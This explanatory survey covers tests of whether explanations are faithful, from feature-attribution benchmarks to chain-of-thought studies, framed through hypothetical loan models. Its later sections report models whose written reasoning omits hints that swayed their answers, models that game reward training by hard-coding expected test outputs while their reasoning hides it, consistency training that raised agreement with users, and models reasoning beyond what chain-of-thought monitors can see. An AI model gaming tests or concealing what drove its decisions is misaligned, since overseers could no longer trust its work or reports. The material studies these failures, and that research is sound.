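The first drop compares the applicant with someone who does not have high debt. The second compares them with someone of average debt, who cannot exist because the value is always 0 or 1. A third method runs the model once with each value and averages the two scores, which gives a drop of 0.22. All three figures are correct. They differ because each uses a different comparison, not because anyone is uncertain about how system A works.

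Only replacing the debt with 0 changes the verdict. When Sun and colleagues compared words and phrases, they counted changed verdicts instead of drops in probability. By that measure, high debt would have a comprehensiveness of 1 with the first replacement and 0 with the second.

The choice of replacement value can completely hide a reason. The applicant's value for clean credit history is already 0, so replacing it with 0 changes nothing and makes the poor history seem irrelevant. Replacing it with the average lowers the score for refusal by 0.09.

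American law offers some guidance. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under the official interpretation, the lender can, for example, choose these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. The first comparison corresponds to a replacement of 0, because nobody with high debt passes system A, and the second to 0.5. Shanklin and colleagues favour the first, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where they fell short.

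The guidance does not specify how to treat factors that act together. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed selecting the reasons with a form of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method divides the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. If the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

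The lender could instead rank each factor by the effect of changing it alone. That would work here but not for the lender that refuses anyone with high debt or a recent default. If an applicant had both, changing either one alone would not reverse the refusal, so neither would count as a reason.

### Removing features and retraining

Even a sensible replacement may create an input unlike any in the model's training data. If a network becomes less confident when grey patches cover part of a photograph, the patches may have hidden something important, or the network may have done worse only because it wasn't trained on patched images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these effects. In every training and test image, the tester blanks out the pixels that an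 explanation method ranks as most important, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with blanks, a drop in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information.

A network classified 76.7% of test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on images altered in this way classified 63.5% correctly. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on, not because information was lost.

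Hooker and colleagues also tried the test on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With ROAR, accuracy stayed level until they had removed the 75% of features that were uninformative.

In ROAR tests on three sets of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

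But retraining can hide a feature's importance to the original network. Suppose system B relies on debt, and the lender deletes debt from all its records and trains a new network. If postcodes contain the same information, the new network will be just as accurate, and debt will seem unimportant even though the original network used it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one under examination, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. ROAR directly measures how much information only the deleted features carried, which is a property of the data.

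RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) can also give attribution maps better scores for the wrong reason. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps in two ways before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet in the paper's 2026 version, one blurring method improved the ROAR results in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. On ROAD, a later variant of the test, the counts were 76 and 78.

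The shape of the deleted area seems to be the reason. On one dataset, a retrained network was 71% accurate after the researchers blanked out random pixels covering half of each image, but only 28% accurate after they blanked out one random rectangle of the same size. Neither choice depended on the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so those methods may owe part of their success to the shape of the areas they removed.

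Developers can avoid retraining for every test by hiding random parts of the input when they first train the model, as Madsen and colleagues did with Steerling-8B. The second lender would have to retrain system B to use this method.

### Randomizing the weights

A simpler test checks only whether an explanation depends on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed it for attributions that mark the important areas of an image. The tester replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. What the network learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what it learned. In a second version, the tester compares maps from the original network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

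*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were independent of the model's parameters, although they performed well on other measures. Their maps may still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that an edge detector also produces coherent outlines that have nothing to do with the decision.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a tool's explanations are faithful. Suppose a tool reports system A's weights with their signs reversed, so that high debt seems to help applicants. The tool passes because its output changes whenever the weights change, but every explanation it gives is wrong. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* draws too strong a conclusion from passing when it takes the changes in its own maps as a sign that they highlight what the model sees.

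A failure is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. If an image contains only one object, both maps may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

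### Tests with a known answer

The researchers knew the right answer for those images because they had made the rule themselves. Another way to know it is to build a model in two parts. The first part selects sentences from a text, and the second makes the decision using only those sentences. DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as inherently faithful. The selections show what text the second part used, but not why the first part chose it.

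*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for explanations of ordinary language models. The model is given a question it can answer from memory and a passage that gives a different answer. For example, the model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the passage gives Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on its memory. A good explanation should rank the words of the passage higher when the model answers "Ankara" than when it answers "Newport".

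Sun and colleagues tested four methods on five open models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the model's memory and the passage conflicted, the top five scores from integrated gradients or attention weights removed about 9% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. Feature ablation, which blanks out one word at a time, typically removed about 20%, but its results varied widely. A new method called MechLight removed about 17% and was the best overall. It finds the component of the network that most favours the chosen answer and highlights the words that component attends to.

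Integrated gradients and attention weights failed even though both score high on the usual deletion-based tests. Integrated gradients often ranked the copied answer near the top when the model had used the passage, but it ranked the words of the passage about as high when the model had answered from memory. Someone who saw only cases where the model had used the passage would have thought the method worked.

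All four methods became less accurate as the text grew longer. When there were two long passages, attention weights and MechLight tended to attribute the answer to the first, and the other two methods tended to attribute it to the second, even when the answer came from elsewhere.

The answer key also has weaknesses. The passage about Ankara also describes Newport County as a club based in Newport, so a model that answers "Newport" might have taken that answer from the passage. The framework covers only short answers that come mainly from one source, whereas system B weighs several hundred numbers at once.

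Tests like these are better at identifying bad methods than at confirming good ones. A method that cannot detect whether a model read "Ankara" in a passage deserves little trust in harder cases. But a method that finds the right object among several may still fail on a network that learned its own rule from a million loans.

### Two models that agree on every past case

Suppose two networks learn from past applications in which everyone from certain postcodes had high debt and nobody else did. One network relies on debt and the other on the postcode. They make the same decision on every past application, but an explanation that is faithful to one network is unfaithful to the other.

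This is a problem for an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind much of the research, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Some researchers have used it to reject methods that give different explanations for models with the same predictions. But if the predictions match only on past cases, the models may reason differently, and researchers could reject a method for faithfully showing that difference.

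An inspector can tell the two networks apart by submitting an application with high debt and a postcode from outside the group. Only one network rates the applicant a bad risk. The combination is new to both networks, so the result is most convincing if it holds across many applications that are otherwise realistic.

No such application exists if two models give the same output for every possible input. The first lender could replace system A's formula with a table that lists the formula's probability for each of the eight kinds of applicant. The table would return the same probabilities without subtracting 2.0 for debt. All eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse depend only on a model's outputs, so none of them can distinguish the table from the formula.

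Whether "debt lowered your score by 2.0" is faithful to the table depends on whether faithfulness concerns the steps inside a model or only its behaviour. The distinction matters to an engineer who wants to change how the lender treats debt, because the formula has one weight to change, while the table has four entries for people with high debt. An applicant has no reason to care, because any change in their circumstances has the same effect under the formula as under the table.

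Jacovi and Goldberg identify a related assumption, that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. This is often reasonable, but it can fail when a small change in the input changes which factor determines the output. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, one based on income and the other on collateral. If an applicant's income limit is 1.00 and their collateral limit is 1.01, income determines the offer. If the income limit rises to 1.02, the offer rises by only 0.01, but collateral now determines it, so a faithful explanation has to change abruptly.

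### Which problems can better experiments solve?

Inspectors can distinguish models that agree only on past cases by collecting or constructing cases in which debt and postcode would lead to different decisions. Realistic replacement values, or training on partly hidden data, can reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can also plant rules in larger and more realistic networks, although these may still differ from networks that developed their own rules during training.

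Someone has to choose what should replace the debt, how to divide a joint effect, and whether the explanation is meant to show that a factor was necessary or that it was enough. Experiments cannot settle these choices. They depend on the purpose of the explanation, and whoever makes them has to publish them with the result.

Explanations are needed because there is no independent record of the true reasons. As Hooker and colleagues put it, nobody would need to estimate what is important to a model if they already knew. A replay of system B records every multiplication, but an explanation is a claim about what those multiplications amount to. The lender can test that claim only by working out what else would be true if it were correct, then checking. If the chart correctly predicts the effect of new changes to a thousand applications, the lender has good evidence for it, but a different explanation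 might have predicted the same effects equally well.

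## Whether a language model's written reasoning is the reasoning that decides

System C writes its paragraph of reasoning before its verdict. A language model computes each new piece of text from all the text before it, so the reasoning can affect the verdict. If the applicant requests an explanation afterwards, that explanation may be accurate, but it cannot have affected the model's decision to refuse the loan.

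However, the verdict need not depend on the paragraph, because the application and the lending policy are still in the input and the model can compute the verdict directly from them. Training that rewards only correct verdicts does not require the model to use what it has written.

Reasoning can mislead the applicant even when it affects the verdict. Suppose the postcode causes the model to write about late payments that it would have ignored in an application from another district, and this text leads it to refuse. The late payments contributed to the refusal, but the applicant won't learn that the postcode is why the model considered them.

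Researchers have found that, in simple settings, some models use their written reasoning and others bypass it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) reports that models had not derived an answer when they finished reading an arithmetic problem. They computed partial answers as they wrote, so the text reflected the computation. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) reports on small models trained on a simple arithmetic task, with errors mixed into the problems and the worked steps. When the steps contained few errors, the models' answers depended on their written reasoning. Above a critical level of errors, changing the reasoning barely changed the answers, because the models had learned to skip steps.

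### Planted hints

Testers can plant a reason for an answer and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and look for the hint in its reasoning. The switch is evidence that the hint affected the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause. An inspector could test system C this way by taking an application that the model approves and adding a note in which the branch manager predicts a refusal.

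*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced such hints and found that models rarely mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, acknowledged hints 39% of the time (cited in Young, 2026, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*).

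Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models with three sets of questions. The hints were the professor's opinion, a line of metadata that gave the answer, and black squares that marked the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. In at least 80% of the switches, the written reasoning did not mention the hint. It almost never mentioned the metadata or the squares.

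The test covers only influences that somebody thought to plant. A model that always acknowledged the influence of professors and branch managers might still never mention the influence of postcodes. Some switches in answer may also have other causes, because almost any edit to a question can change an answer the model was unsure of.

### Three scores for the same reasoning

Someone also has to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young tested how much this judgment matters, using 498 questions, five types of hint and 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models switched to the hinted answer, which was always wrong, in 10,276 cases. Young then had three classifiers label the reasoning in each case.

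One classifier searched the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". A second applied the same patterns, and when none matched, three language models decided by majority vote. The third, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

| Model | Patterns only | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
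| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Each percentage is the share of cases that a classifier labelled faithful. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Switching from the patterns combined with the vote to Claude Sonnet 4 moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third.

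Those two classifiers disagreed on 27% of the cases. The shares of cases they labelled faithful differed most for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Of the 2,034 such cases, the patterns and vote labelled 97% faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 54% faithful. In 883 of these cases only the patterns and vote chose "faithful", and in two only Claude Sonnet 4 did. For hints that involved a grader, the shares were 81% and 78%, respectively.

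Young traces the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. In a typical case, a model's written reasoning mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and also arrives at B. The pattern search finds the mention of the professor and labels the reasoning faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 labels it unfaithful, on the grounds that the text presents the analysis as an independent route to B and does not give the hint as a reason.

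Young considers both readings defensible, but for someone who wants to know why the model answered B, it matters more whether the model says it relied on the hint. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. If system C wrote "The applicant lives in the northern district, but the late payments alone justify a refusal", and the district had changed the verdict, the mention of the district would give an inspector a useful lead, but the sentence would mislead the applicant.

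Claude Sonnet 4 was sometimes more lenient than the patterns. In one case it treated the phrase "expected format", which the patterns had missed, as an implicit reference to a metadata hint. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was right more often, and all three read only the text, so none could check what the model had actually used. Young therefore recommends publishing the range of results from several classifiers. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but they used a different prompt, model version and classifier, so their figure does not contradict the much higher ones in the table.

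### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also test written reasoning without planting a hint, by altering the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mainly with a 175-billion-parameter model. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected reasoning to help.

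"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (Lanham et al., 2023) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning in four ways. The first test cuts the reasoning off early and makes the model answer at once. The second inserts a mistake into one step and lets the model continue from there. The third replaces the whole text with meaningless symbols such as dots. The fourth rewords the first part without changing its meaning and has the model write the rest again. If the answer depends on the content of the reasoning, the first three tests should often change the answer and the rewording should not.

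Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use a finer measure than whether the answer changed:

score = (probability of the original answer with the original reasoning) - (its probability with the altered reasoning)

If system C gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 after its own paragraph and 0.88 after a row of dots, the score is 0.02, so the paragraph made almost no difference. If the probability after the dots is 0.40 instead, the score is 0.50.

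Reasoning can be correct and still score low, because a model may not need it to answer an easy question. Similarly, someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a correct derivation without needing it. Reasoning can also score high while leaving out a factor that influenced the decision. For example, if the postcode led system C to write about late payments, replacing that paragraph with dots could reverse the refusal. The score would then be high even though the paragraph never mentioned the postcode.

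Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning can also produce ambiguous results. If the model notices the mistake and corrects it in writing, the answer may stay the same even though it depends on the text. If the model gives the right answer without correcting the mistake, it must have used computation that it did not write down. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites such silent corrections as evidence that written chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning can be unsound.

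*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the research that followed. Tests of this kind showed signs of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models. Other studies found that models can keep writing long after they have reached an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task.

### Making the model forget a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model's weights instead of its written reasoning. They divided the reasoning into steps and trained the model to make the content of one step at a time less likely. Then they asked the question again and had the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had been using the knowledge expressed in that step.

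By the original standard, a chain of thought is faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. Sun and colleagues also compute the share of steps that have this effect. If a chain has five steps and unlearning two of them changes the answer, the share is 0.4.

This test can show that written reasoning fairly reports what the model relied on, even when cutting the text would not. A model may ignore its written reasoning and still base its answer on the same facts. But testers can only make the model unlearn steps that the reasoning contains. If system C never writes about postcodes, they have no step about postcodes to remove. The method also works poorly for mathematics and code, because a number or operator in one step appears in many unrelated calculations.

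Unlearning is also imprecise. When Zaman and Srivastava applied it to the small model Gemma 3 4B, it reduced the probability of the targeted steps by only 13 to 31% on average and changed up to 8% of the answers to other questions. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds a control that the original test lacked by unlearning irrelevant knowledge and text with the words shuffled. These also produced substantial faithfulness scores, so some answers change because unlearning disturbs the model, regardless of what the step contained.

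### Predicting other decisions from the reasoning

Testers can also measure what ISO/IEC calls behavioural accuracy, in this case how well the written reasoning lets a reader predict other decisions. They give system C's paragraph to a person or another language model, ask what verdict to expect on the same application without the late payments, and compare the prediction with the verdict system C gives on that changed application. They repeat this with many applications and changes.

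*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses such checks as a function that compares a model's description of its behaviour with the behaviour itself. In its simplest form, it gives 0 if the two are consistent and -1 if they conflict. Each of a model's responses can look coherent on its own, and the conflict appears only when a person compares several. If system C gives late payments as its reason for refusing an applicant, but also refuses the same applicant when the record is clean, the score is -1.

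The test comes close to what an applicant needs because it measures whether they could use the stated reason to predict the decision if their circumstances changed. It can also expose an influence like the postcode even if nobody suspected it, since the predictions will fail for applicants from certain districts. But the reasoning has to be specific enough to support a prediction. A paragraph that lists late payments, debts and "overall risk" is compatible with either decision on the changed application.

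### Measuring how information reaches the answer

The tests so far require testers to invent a suitable change for each task. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, instead propose general measures of whether information passes from the prompt P to the answer A through the chain of thought C, or bypasses it. They set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who saw only the reasoning could tell what the answer would be.
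- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, so once that person knows the reasoning, the prompt tells them almost nothing more about the answer.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Reasoning can meet one requirement and fail another. If system C writes a persuasive case for refusal but computes the verdict directly from the application, its reasoning is sufficient but not necessary. If the postcode affects the verdict without passing through the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete.

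Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by having a separate language model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. For completeness and necessity, they compute the gradient of the model's error on the answer with respect to each piece of text, which shows how sensitive the answer is to that piece. They then add up the sizes of these gradients. If the total is 10, with 6 from the prompt, 3 from the reasoning and 1 from the answer itself, the prompt's share is 0.6 and the reasoning's share is 0.3. They treat a lower prompt share and a higher reasoning share as signs of faithfulness.

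They also block the connections between the answer and either the prompt or the reasoning, and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift. Like deleting a feature from system A, this creates a situation the model did not meet in training.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The measure that blocked the reasoning rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful, and the one that blocked the prompt was hard to interpret when a model was nearly certain of its answer.

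This is a weak test, because with only two models a useless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The measure was also compared against judgments about hints, which Young found to vary with the judge. The gradient shares could also depend on the length of the chain of thought, since a longer one contributes more terms to the sum.

### Is reasoning that omits a hint unfaithful or only incomplete?

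Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought often diverge from how models reach decisions, and that the resulting explanations are plausible but untrustworthy. Besides silent corrections, they cite Turpin and colleagues' finding that reordering the options in a question could change a model's answer. The written reasoning didn't mention the order and supported whichever option the model had chosen.

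Zaman and Srivastava reply that testers who rely on hints confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A language model carries out an enormous number of operations in parallel, and any short text has to leave most of them out. On this view, reasoning that doesn't mention the professor may still describe part of what led to the answer.

They support this with three experiments. In the first, they applied other tests to the reasoning that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. For one model, Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the text with dots changed roughly 20 to 40% of the answers influenced by the professor's opinion. Where the unlearning test could be used on this model, at least half of the chains contained a step that passed. In their 2026 version, Zaman and Srivastava add reasoning models and again find that other tests contradict many of the hint test's results. The unlearning results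 need caution, given the scores that the same procedure gives to irrelevant text.

In the second experiment, they had each model answer every hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. For a question where n answers followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, the estimate is

1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance for Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 90% at k = 16, while it stayed below 50% for the other two models. For the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

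If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one mention, whatever the reason for the omissions. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise in mentions as evidence that models often omit the professor for lack of space, but the rise does not show this, because additional attempts do not make any single answer longer. An applicant who receives one explanation would still have only a 13% chance of learning about the influence.

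The third experiment is the most informative. Zaman and Srivastava combined prompts with and without the hint with the reasoning written for each, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Applied to system C and the applicant's postcode, the procedure might give these invented results:

| Postcode in the application | Reasoning taken from | Probability of refusal |
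|---|---|---|
| Other district | Other district | 0.20 |
| Applicant's district | Other district | 0.35 |
| Other district | Applicant's district | 0.70 |
| Applicant's district | Applicant's district | 0.80 |

Changing only the postcode raises the probability by 0.15 (the direct effect), while changing only the reasoning raises it by 0.50 (the indirect effect). Most of the postcode's influence therefore comes through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the postcode.

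When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found a statistically significant indirect effect for every model and set of questions, even when the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. Unmentioned hints can thus affect the answer by changing what the model writes. But an indirect effect does not prove that the model used the text to decide. A paragraph that ends by recommending refusal will make a refusal more likely even if the model had decided to refuse before writing it.

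These tests include only answers that switched when the testers added a hint, so reasoning that omits the hint omits the influence that reversed the decision. A good summary can leave out minor influences, but it should include that one. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission does not make everything else in the reasoning false, but calling the reasoning incomplete is a poor defence of it. If a different postcode would have led to a refused applicant's approval, a paragraph about late payments fails as an explanation, whether people call it unfaithful or incomplete.

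### Training for faithful reasoning

If the tests all measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this with three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. They then evaluated the model on the other tests.

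Training on one way of corrupting the reasoning improved the score for another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. About 36 would have improved by chance if training had affected only its target. In 8 of 12 cases, models trained to respond to inserted mistakes became less stable when the reasoning was only reworded. Training on the unlearning measure improved scores on other measures more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25.

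A higher score can also come from better writing. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a model chose "a spa trip" as a way to improve health, although it had written that spas might not improve health. After training, the model chose the same answer and wrote that rest is good for health. The new text supports the answer better, but this alone does not show that it is closer to what caused the answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no measure has been shown to be correct, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning.

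Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva go further in the title of their 2026 paper, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, cited in Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. According to the paper's subtitle, it evaluates the metrics against ground truth, meaning cases where the right answer is known.

Jia and colleagues changed how models learn instead of rewarding high faithfulness scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful ones more likely. In one of their methods, only the computation for the written reasoning contributes directly to the adjustment. This makes it harder for the model to learn a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

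Jia and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it, while models trained with the new method mentioned it much more often. The researchers then altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning to see which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the prompt came to matter more than the reasoning. With the new method, the reasoning mattered at least about as much as the prompt, so the additional mentions helped determine the answer.

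In another task, models had to repair faulty programs and received a reward for passing a set of visible tests. They learned to write programs that simply listed the expected answers. These passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models' written reasoning almost never showed that they were doing this. With the new method, the models still did it, but their reasoning often showed it.

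In a third experiment, Jia and colleagues tested whether the effect would carry over to a situation absent from training. They trained a model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only afterwards. The model followed these hints about as often as a model trained in the ordinary way, but its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one. For the ordinary model, that rate fell as training went on. These models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems.

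Researchers have also trained models on counterfactual prediction, rewarding reasoning that helps another model predict what the first would do if the input changed. Training can make reasoning and behaviour consistent by changing either one, so consistency alone is not enough. System C would be perfectly consistent if it refused applicants because of their postcodes and wrote that it did. Pres and colleagues, who favour training for consistency, cite an experiment in which such training made models more likely to agree with their users.

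### Reasoning that is useful for monitoring

Monitorability is how useful a model's written reasoning is for catching particular problems, such as discrimination or cheating on tests. The reasoning need not faithfully describe each decision, as long as it reveals the problem often enough. Even a faithful chain of thought can be so long or obscure that a monitor overlooks the sentence that matters.

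Suppose the postcode influences many of system C's refusals, and the reasoning mentions it in 13% of those refusals. Most of the affected applicants receive a misleading explanation. But an inspector who reads the reasoning behind 50 such refusals has only about one chance in a thousand of finding no mention of the postcode, if the mentions are independent. Zaman and Srivastava's measure of repeated attempts is therefore a better guide to what an inspector could discover than to what an applicant will be told. Even so, 50 explanations that don't mention the postcode would not prove that it plays no part, since in some settings, such as the metadata hints, models almost never mentioned the influence.

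Monitoring a model's written reasoning is most dependable on tasks that the model cannot do without writing it out, and there are fewer and fewer such tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other oversight methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring that reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

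Comparing one loan application with a page of policy is far easier than solving the problems in such studies, so a current model could probably reach system C's verdict without writing anything. The third lender therefore has little reason to assume that the paragraph determines the verdict. The lender can learn more about what does by running the same application with the late payments removed, and again with a different postcode, than by studying the paragraph.

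## Traceability: reconstructing where a decision came from

The third lender can rerun the refused application only if it has kept everything the model received, including the policy and the credit register's reply, and can still run the same model version. Someone tracing a decision can work from such records or from the model's computation.

### What the definitions require

The EU's expert group defines traceability through documentation. Its guidelines, as PANELFIT restates them, call on organisations to document their datasets, how the data was gathered and labelled, the algorithms and the system's decisions "to the best possible standard". This documentation should help people find out why a decision was wrong and avoid repeating the mistake.

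*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as traceable if an external auditor can follow the causal chain of the whole decision process from input to output. By this definition, no system that relies on an opaque model is traceable. Even a system made only of readable parts may be untraceable if it is too large.

Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, requires an organisation to establish how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) lists a transparent design process and reproducibility among Kroll's conditions, and structured logs among the tools.

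If the first lender kept no records, system A would meet Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition of traceability, because anyone could follow the sum. It would not meet the expert group's definition, because nobody could find out where the debt figure came from. System B with excellent records would meet the expert group's definition but not Kuznietsov and colleagues'. Both systems would fail Kroll's test if the lenders could not say why they had built them or chosen a pass mark of 0.5.

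Tracing a decision can mean reconstructing the events that led to it, finding the sources of its content, or following the computation inside the model.

### The record of events

Suppose system C works as an agent. It queries the credit register, retrieves a page of the lending policy and writes a refusal, which a loan officer approves. To reconstruct these events, the lender needs the application, the exact prompt, the model version and its settings, the retrieved page, the register query and its result, the model's full output, and the officer's name and the time of approval.

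*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adds the options the agent considered and its justifications for choosing among them. System C's written reasoning is the only record of these, and it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

A plain log lists events in time order, and a provenance graph also shows how they depend on one another. PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has three kinds of node. Entities are things such as documents and verdicts, activities are things that happen, such as a run of the model, and agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible. For the refused loan, part of the graph might look like this.

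| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | was generated by | Model run, 14:02 |
| Model run | used | Application, policy version 12, credit report |
| Model run | was associated with | System C, model version 5 |
| Credit report | was generated by | Register query, 14:01 |
| Register query | used | Applicant's name and date of birth |
| Approval, 14:03 | used | Refusal |
| Approval | was associated with | Loan officer |

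An inspector can follow the relations back from the refusal to the register query. The lender searched only by name and date of birth, so the debt may belong to somebody else who shares both. If the register withdraws a faulty report, the lender can also follow the relations forward to find every decision that used it.

*Decision Provenance* (2018) recommends keeping such records across connected systems. The records would include who supplied and received the data, how each system was configured and what staff did. The paper also notes that organisations can use the records to intervene in advance. For example, the lender could block any run that is about to use a withdrawn report.

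The relation "used" means only that the run received an item. PROV has a separate relation, "was derived from", because an activity can use something that doesn't affect its output. The graph would look the same whether the applicant's postcode or the late payments caused the refusal.

### Measuring the quality of a log

A simple measure of completeness is the share of decisions for which the log contains every required item. Small gaps in individual items can lower this share considerably. If the lender requires ten items and independently records each one 99% of the time, all ten are present for 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% of decisions, so about 956 of every 10,000 decisions lack at least one item.

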